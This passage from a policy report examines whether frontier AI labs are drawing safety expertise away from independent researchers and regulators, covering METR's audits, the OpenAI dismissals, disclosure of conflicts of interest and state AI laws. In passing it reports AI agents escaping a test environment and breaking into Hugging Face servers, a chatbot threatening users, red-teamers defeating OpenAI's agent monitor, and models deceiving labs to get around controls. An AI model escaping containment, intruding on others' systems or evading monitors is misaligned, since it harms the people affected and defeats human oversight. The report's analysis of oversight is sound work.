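At least five of these nine are on leave, and only one has clearly resigned. The list is certainly incomplete, since journalists tend to notice famous people. If universities employed about 8,500 AI researchers, nearly 300 would move to industry each year at the 2021 rate, and few of those moves would make the news. Researchers who turn a lab down get even less coverage.

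Researchers on leave may return and teach students what they learned at a lab. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes they will, but he expects most of his colleagues who joined labs on leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a lab's computing resources and go back to working with poorly equipped students. Levinstein was on leave at Anthropic before his move became permanent. The older census data are slightly more encouraging, because about 30 percent of the researchers who left universities did not remain in industry over the next five years. People on leave should find it easier to return, since they still have a university post.

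Someone on leave can also be harder to replace, because the university may have to keep the post open. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reported that two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, would be away from Stanford that year.

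Before ChatGPT, many company labs let established academics keep a part-time university post and go on teaching. Academics with these joint posts are not independent of the company. Fortune (2025) found that professors disagreed about whether such arrangements had become less common.

The same is true of leave, though the public may not realise it. Jones was named to a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, and Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert, but he now works for a company with a large stake in how officials respond to AI.

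The economists' moves probably reduced independent scrutiny more than Tsimerman's did. Imas, Jones and Korinek were already studying a question on which governments need outside advice. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench of experts" who know the technology and have the public's trust. She was confident that the three would push their companies to release more data, but said it would be a loss if they couldn't speak freely. Tsimerman made his name in mathematics, so OpenAI gained a safety researcher without taking an established one from a university. However, he can't become an independent safety expert while he works there.

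Chandar and Frazier (2026), academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, warn in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They say that friends and colleagues at both universities have left. They think the problem goes beyond the number of people leaving, because lab employees use models months ahead of anything the public can see, and AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Outside experts can therefore fall behind even if none of them leaves.

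### Company ties in published papers

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked for company ties in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They searched the authors' stated affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd", and found that 27.65 percent of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below 25 percent from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

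Only 2.7 percent of all the papers were written entirely by company authors, so about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from elsewhere. Company authors were more common at prestigious conferences, appearing on 35 percent of papers at EMNLP but only 18 percent of workshop papers. Papers with company authors may have been better, or the leading conferences may have preferred the kind of research that companies do.

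As author lists get longer, the share of papers with a company author can rise even if the share of authors who work for companies stays the same. If 8 percent of authors worked for companies and were spread randomly across papers, about 28 percent of papers with four authors would include at least one of them, compared with 49 percent of papers with eight authors. Longer author lists could therefore explain part of the increase since 2018.

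Bosten and Kleinberg count all these papers as having a conflict of interest. An affiliation is printed on the paper itself, but a grant or a consulting fee appears only if the authors mention it. Unlike the American Economic Association, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. The study's figures therefore leave out university researchers who took company money without taking a company post.

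### Safety researchers

These studies can't show how many safety researchers work inside and outside frontier labs. Akcigit and colleagues classify people by the field in which they publish most, such as machine learning or computer vision, and safety is not one of their categories. They would also miss most philosophers and economists who study AI. The two studies define industry differently. A METR employee would count as industry in Akcigit and colleagues' census study but not in Bosten and Kleinberg's, which groups nonprofits with universities.

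To tell whether the outside group is shrinking, researchers would need to count safety specialists in labs, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, using the same definitions in at least two different years. The share outside the labs alone would not be enough. Suppose a field grows from 100 safety researchers, 60 of them outside the labs, to 300, with 120 outside. The outside share falls from 60 to 40 percent, but the number of outside researchers doubles.

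That would be absorption without depletion, at least in numbers. The census data suggest roughly the same thing happened to AI researchers in universities up to 2021, although their number grew much more slowly than in this example. The outside group could still have weakened if the labs had hired its best people, or if the number of models to check had grown faster than the group.

The reports from 2026 can't settle this, because they list people who joined labs but don't count those who started independent careers or left a lab. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, for example, recently moved from MIT to a professorship at Harvard's Kennedy School and says he will never work for a big technology company. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research for a time, left the company in May. She now warns that data on how people use chatbots can't show which workers are about to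 lose their jobs.

Even an accurate count of people outside the labs would overstate how many were independent. Casper told Tiku that most people on his floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. That hope could restrain them, much as the hope of a board seat can restrain an economist. Casper would accept lab money through a third party, partly because federal science funding has become uncertain.

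## Which patterns carry over to AI safety research?

The clearest similarity is that frontier labs control the evidence, deciding what external evaluators can see and how much of it they can publish. Evaluators also depend on the labs for access. In at least one case, researchers left their company ties out of an article on AI policy. There is weaker evidence that labs' support favours some kinds of safety research over others.

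In the table, "shown" means direct evidence supports the claim. "Plausible" means the claim fits how labs work or what happened in a similar industry, but direct evidence is missing or disputed. An "unsupported" claim may still be true, but there is little reason yet to believe it.

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Labs control which evidence external evaluators can publish | Shown |
| Labs hold back unfavourable safety papers by their own staff | Plausible |
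| Fear of dismissal discourages lab staff from talking to evaluators | Plausible |
| Labs' support favours alignment and testing over harms in use | Plausible |
| Labs' support discourages research on limiting AI development | Unsupported |
| Authors of AI policy work leave out company ties | Shown in one article |
| Undisclosed ties are common in AI safety research | Plausible |
| Dependence on access affects how METR works with labs | Shown |
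| Dependence on labs or donors has changed METR's main conclusions | Unsupported |

### Control of data and publication

Social media research is the closest recent parallel, because technology companies hold most of the data about their own products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave the US Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence about risks to children who used its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

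A company can also keep control while it works with outsiders. In 2020 Meta and a group of academics studied how its platforms affected the US election. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Readers learned about them only after publication, even though the researchers had registered their plans in advance, as medical researchers do with trials.

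The best-known dispute over a technology company's review of its own scientists' papers took place at Google. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, lost her job after a disagreement about a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper, but Google said she had resigned.

Labs sometimes publish bad news about themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then brought in METR to investigate. Microsoft was less open after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. These cases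 show that companies can choose what to disclose, but they don't show how many unfavourable safety papers companies hold back.

### What METR could see and publish

The best-documented example of a lab's control over outside research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers over about 11 weeks. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

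METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought the most likely cause was help from AI itself. METR also warned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much.

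The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It also let METR tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is serious, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its rate of progress could help its rivals do the same, which would worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive.

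The missing evidence matters more because experts might read it differently. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff did not entirely agree. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside checks can't yet work like ordinary audits, because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims and there is no settled way to measure whether a system might escape human control. Accountants can vouch for a company's books without publishing every receipt because they largely agree on the rules. Without such rules for evaluating AI risk, other specialists need to see the evidence to judge METR's conclusion.

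Still, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had said in a risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was accurate if that figure was right, but most readers would probably have imagined something well short of two. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

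These terms were much better than those in BP's contracts with Gulf scientists, which barred publication for at least three years. METR published its conclusion within days of finishing its work, and could say that evidence was missing.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

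Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

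Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can speak to an evaluator in good faith and still share something that company policy forbids, especially if nobody has clearly distinguished helping an investigation from leaking. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether the punishment was fair.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining researchers have a reason to be more careful with evaluators. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An evaluator inside a lab depends on employees to explain what the data mean and to mention problems it hasn't thought to ask about. If employees become cautious, the evaluator can learn less even if it keeps all its formal access.

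Outsiders still published criticism of OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October METR released the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that OpenAI still tolerated unwelcome findings from outsiders it had invited in, but not that its staff felt free to speak to them.

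### Which safety questions get support

Safety researchers work on very different questions. Some try to make models pursue the aims people intend (alignment), and some test what models can do. Others study harms in use, such as a chatbot's effects on lonely teenagers, or ask whether governments should limit AI development. Alignment and testing can also help a lab improve its products, so a lab has more reason to support them than research on harms or limits.

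Social media companies' ties to researchers are also more common in some topics than others. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Articles about people sharing misinformation were more likely than average to have an author with ties to a technology company, while articles about the dynamics of the platforms were less likely to. This pattern would suit a company that preferred the public to blame misinformation on users rather than on the company's design choices, but the study can't show whether the companies changed scientists' interests or chose scientists who already had them.

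The companies' support was also concentrated. The researchers added up the years in which each author had received company funding or collaborated with company employees, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie to a company. Holman and Bruner's model of selection would predict this, but companies may instead have sought out scientists who were already successful.

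Frontier labs can influence which questions researchers study through access as well as money. Researchers need a lab's permission to test its internal monitoring system, and they might need its usage records to study how chatbots affect teenagers. But a sociologist could also interview the teenagers, and a lawyer can study limits on AI development without any help from a lab. If labs mostly open their systems to people who test models, those people will have more to publish, and students who want to work with the newest models will have a reason to join them. A fellowship that comes with model access could have the same effect, even if the lab never tells anyone what to study.

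But research might lean toward testing even without the labs' support. Casper and colleagues argue that scientists neglect harms that are hard to measure, and give bias in language models as an example. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group, but subtler stereotypes remain in the words it associates with that group. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights. That preference was common in the field before most of today's safety teams existed.

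Drug companies supported a method that made their heart rhythm drugs look safe, whereas testing often makes a lab's models or safeguards look worse, as with the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. If labs are selecting research, they seem to be selecting it for its topic more than its findings. That could still mislead governments, which might learn much more about whether AI agents can sabotage a laboratory than about what chatbots do to their users.

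There is less evidence for the claim that labs discourage research on limiting AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. His appeal doesn't settle the question, because a company might welcome a slowdown that also binds its rivals but dislike research that recommends limits on itself alone. A better test would be whether people who narrowly won a lab's grant or fellowship later chose different topics from those who narrowly missed out.

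### Ties that readers don't see

In the social media study, 49 percent of the articles had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20 percent disclosed any such tie. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one. About a third of the articles handled by academic editors went to an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published articles disclosed those editors' ties.

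Some of these omissions are less serious than they sound. The most common tie was having collaborated with a company's employees, and a tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the article was about another company's platform. Many authors probably never thought of an old joint paper with someone at Microsoft as a conflict. But the researchers relied on public records, which miss a lot. Editors' CVs showed that those records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which companies funded the editors.

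A similar omission occurred in AI policy. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the researchers added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the companies.

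People in the field would have known about many of these jobs, but legislators are less likely to know where computer scientists work. A reader who saw only university names could not tell that some authors had a financial stake in how soon regulation came. Still, all five authors may have sincerely held the article's position. Most of the 17 authors had no such undisclosed affiliation, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article's position and chose it as an example, so their finding doesn't show how common such omissions are.

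Better conference rules would help only partly. A disclosure rule at the Association for Computational Linguistics would have given readers of the papers that Bosten and Kleinberg studied more information about authors' industry ties. But *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* already asked authors about ties over the previous three to five years, and authors still didn't disclose most of the ties in the social media study. Conference rules also don't cover policy articles, where a company affiliation may matter most.

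### Who supports the external evaluators

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the labs it evaluates. However, it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that labs charge for. METR uses the tokens for engineering and its own research as well as for evaluations. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars are incompatible with independence. The tokens don't enrich anyone at METR, but they make its research cheaper, and a lab could stop providing them.

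Gyges also looks at METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR has since received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always intended the money it gave RAND to go to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

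These ties are conflicts of interest, whether or not anyone acted on them. In the donors' defence, few other people were willing to pay for this research, and investors who cared only about Anthropic's share price would have little reason to fund an organisation that publicly disputes the company's safety claims. Routing a grant through RAND also puts another institution between the donor and METR.

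Personal ties may be harder to avoid than financial ones. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some lab staff. Kwak's idea of cultural capture suggests why these ties could matter. With only about 35 employees, METR may also struggle to keep staff off evaluations of labs where they have friends.

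The best evidence that dependence affects METR comes from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had approval over which non-public evidence appeared in the report. METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the process and how readily it challenged redactions. For example, the process let companies leave the project silently. The report also left out some details that supported its main claims, without specifically noting the omissions. METR did not let the companies approve the report as a whole, and sent them a draft a week before publication only as notice.

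This looks like the accommodation that Zingales described between regulators and firms with useful information. But METR has criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak survey of its staff. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

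Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it has brought in SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators. In October, five months after METR's first critical review, Anthropic began giving METR's team access similar to an employee's, which suggests that it did not punish METR for the criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he also supports this kind of access.

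Gyges's strongest objection is that the labs can still withdraw access. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, so excluding them all would break a public promise. But a lab could replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one and still claim to have kept its promise. METR has so far mostly criticized how well companies supported their claims and how openly they reported them. A finding that a lab should withhold a profitable new model would strain the arrangement much more.

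## Where do the precedents break down for AI safety research?

People at frontier labs say more in public about the dangers of their work than experts tied to drug, finance and energy companies usually did. But outsiders have less power to check the labs than drug regulators have to check drug makers. AI disasters may also come with little warning, so officials would have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

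### Warnings from inside the labs

Many safety researchers joined frontier labs because they feared what advanced AI could do. By contrast, the pain specialists paid by opioid makers and the engineers in Japan's "nuclear village" mostly told people the danger was small.

Lab leaders also warn about their own technology, whereas Exxon's chief executives cast doubt on warming that their scientists had predicted. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. Fortune (2026) reported similar warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The same week, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

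But a company can warn about a technology while racing to build it. In the same post, OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) points out that AI executives have a financial incentive to exaggerate the power of their products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab's general warnings about AI are weak evidence that it would say a model already on sale is unsafe, because general warnings do it little harm and may even impress investors, while a specific one could harm it a great deal.

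Researchers' fears about AI can also affect who works at labs. Labs attract people who think AI is dangerous but that careful companies should build it anyway, while people who think nobody should build it are unlikely to apply. A lab's staff could therefore be worried and honest and still nearly all agree on whether AI should be built, which is the question that matters most to governments.

### Safety work inside the product

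A cardiologist who consulted for a drug company could report that a drug was dangerous but usually couldn't make it safer, whereas safety researchers at an AI lab can change how a model learns and how the company monitors it.

On 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In August it tightened security around its Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

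According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the week after the August restrictions. Researchers used 17 percent more on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. It follows that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions clearly affected the model that worried OpenAI, but they barely reduced the company's reinforcement learning overall.

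OpenAI doesn't say whether safety staff or executives made these decisions. This matters because TEPCO's civil engineers, like OpenAI's safety staff, worked inside the company, and a senior manager overruled them.

Safety work can also make a model more capable and easier to sell; customers want a model that reliably follows instructions, for example. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected a model's general ability. A lab could therefore report better safety scores just because its models had become more capable, and a researcher who joined to reduce the danger might help bring it about sooner. Working inside the lab probably helps most when the safer choice is also good for business.

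### What the law makes companies hand over

An American drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed its trials, and it has to give the agency the data as well as its own conclusions. Frontier labs have no legal duty as strong as this.

The European Union comes closest with its AI Act, which requires companies to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, ask them to withdraw a model from the market, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But it prefers to start with informal talks, and it may lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that called the planned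 staffing of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Most duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

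These summaries give outsiders much less to check than a drug company's trial data would. The AI company writes them, and it can remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains what kind of information it removed and why. The public can't obtain the internal-use summaries through a records request. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and its attorney general's suspicions.

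Illinois tried to fix that weakness in July 2026, when it became the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028. Auditors can see unredacted documents. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on what they find.

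The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and can forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies. State officials who ask for the audit report may receive a redacted version. The audit checks whether the company met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own safety plan, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

| | Evidence the company must provide | Outside check | Strongest sanction |
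|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Trial data before sale | FDA review | No approval, so no sale |
| EU AI Act | Notice of advanced models, and information on request | Commission can request access to models | Fine of 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| California | Summaries of risk assessments | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar summaries | None required | $3 million for later violations |
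| Illinois | Similar summaries and a redacted audit report | Yearly audit from 2028 | $3 million for later violations |

(The New York and Illinois penalties come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.)

PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 allowing the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developers agreed. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press noted that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

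By December a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

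An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits every six months by federally licensed organisations. Licensing could make auditors less dependent on pleasing the companies that pay them. But the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, probably including Illinois's audit requirement.

The law therefore leaves outsiders worse off with AI than with drugs, though the gap is narrowing. Even full access wouldn't guarantee the right answer. The FDA reviewed the heart rhythm drugs and still accepted the wrong measure of success. An AI regulator with all of a lab's data would also need experts who could tell when the lab had tested the wrong thing.

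### Models anyone can study

Outsiders can study open-weight AI models without a lab's permission, and the lab can't veto or redact their research. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and examine its inner workings. Critics of TEPCO had no reactor of their own to test, and a trial like CAST took years and public money.

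The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which trail the models that lab employees use. An academic who studies an open-weight model may therefore be working on a system well behind those that most need checking. She could still show that a method for detecting deception is unreliable, which would be useful to every lab, but she couldn't find out whether a lab's newest model can escape from a test environment or how well the lab supervises its agents.

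### A small field

Losing a few experts matters more in AI safety than in most of medicine. The FDA's consultants found several possible replacements for each adviser with a conflict-of-interest waiver, but METR has only about 35 employees. If a lab hired three of them, METR would lose nearly a tenth of its staff, and perhaps everyone who knew how to run a particular test.

Japan's nuclear village is a closer match for AI safety research than medicine is, because people in such a small field have a strong personal reason not to offend future colleagues.

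A small field can also recover quickly. AI safety draws on mathematics, computer science and other large subjects, so a university or nonprofit can recruit people who have never worked on it, as OpenAI did with Jacob Tsimerman. One experienced researcher who leaves a lab for an independent post makes more difference to the field than one doctor making a similar move would make to medicine. But newcomers need time to learn, and much of the experience with the newest models is inside the labs.

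### Disasters without early data

The CAST trial exposed the danger of two heart drugs within months by counting deaths. Researchers may be able to measure some harms from AI in a similar way, such as a chatbot's effects on teenagers. But many safety researchers worry most about a rare catastrophe, and several years without one would be little evidence of how likely it is. If the risk were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

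Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those successes were part of why engineers neglected safety warnings, but they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20.

This makes nuclear power a better precedent than medicine. Fukushima Daiichi had operated for about 40 years before the tsunami. TEPCO at least had evidence of earlier tsunamis, while nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. Officials with so little data have to rely more on expert judgement, so a conflict of interest among those experts can do more harm.

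Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. If they are right, independent experts can't prove that their fears are justified any more than a lab can prove that its models are safe.

Near misses and experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers can test an AI model in thousands of simulated emergencies, which nobody could do with a working reactor, although the model might behave differently in real use. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious near miss. A European trade group quoted by Tech Policy Press called it the first autonomous intrusion on record.

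California's law may not require a lab to report a near miss in which its agents break into another company's servers but injure nobody and do less than $1 billion of damage. The lab would generally have to report it only if a model had deceived the lab to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. The Great American AI Act would not require actual harm, but its definition of an incident leaves out deception.

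### Resignations and whistleblowers

Experts in the older industries sometimes spoke out, but they often did so late, like Russell Portenoy on opioids, or suffered greatly for it, like Roger Winkle on encainide. By contrast, AI researchers have repeatedly resigned and warned the public while the technology was still developing.

In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained why in the *New York Times*. She objected to the company's advertising plans because users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared the chatbot could manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the same week and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". Two co-founders of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also resigned, but their reasons were unclear.

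Hitzig's departure was more informative than Sharma's. Hitzig described a business plan that outsiders could examine and criticise, whereas Sharma's letter barely mentioned Anthropic and didn't say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work but told CNN that he had not been its head of safety. Even an informative resignation like Hitzig's leaves the lab with one fewer internal critic.

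Contracts can make speaking out expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Few people would risk $2 million, so the silence of other former employees doesn't show that they were satisfied.

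American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector workers who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It bars developers from preventing or punishing reports of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

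The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Others have to rely on an older state law about reporting violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

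SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists or external evaluators, so it offers little protection to someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

SB 53's protection also doesn't cover less catastrophic harms. OpenAI fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister after she raised concerns about child safety and opposed a feature that would allow sexual content. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Even if she was right about the feature, the danger probably wouldn't have met the law's definition of a catastrophe.

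In June 2026 Senator Chris Coons and Senator Grassley, who had investigated the opioid makers' payments to medical societies, proposed broader whistleblower protection in an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

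### Research done by AI

The number of independent experts may become a less reliable measure of how much they can check, because AI agents now do a growing share of research. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000 a day.

These amounts come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days. The lower figure is well above what university AI researchers earned on average between 2011 and 2021, so a university might be able to hire a researcher but not equip her as well as OpenAI would.

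The agents' working hours overstate how much research they get done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

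AI could partly make up for depletion if outsiders had good access to it. A few experienced researchers could decide what to test and leave much of the coding and analysis to agents. But OpenAI expects computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink, and the labs have far more computing power than universities. Researchers with more agents could gain influence over their field, at least if their employers let them publish, like the most productive researchers in Holman and Bruner's model.

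Independent researchers who use a lab's agents also become more dependent on the lab. They could reduce this dependence by using rival companies' models or open-weight ones. A public source of computing power would help too. SB 53 includes a plan for one, called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if California funds it.

### How the differences compare

| Difference | AI case compared with the precedents | Best reply |
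|---|---|---|
| Insiders warn about the technology | Better | General warnings cost little and can coexist with commercial pressure |
| Safety staff can change the product | Mostly better | The same work can make models more capable and marketable |
| Labs have weaker duties to hand over evidence | Worse than drugs | US and EU rules are tightening |
| Outsiders can study open-weight models | Somewhat better | These models trail the best closed ones by months |
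| The field is small | Worse than medicine, similar to nuclear power | People from larger fields can join it |
| A catastrophe may give no early data | Worse than drugs, closer to nuclear power | Near misses and repeated tests give some evidence |
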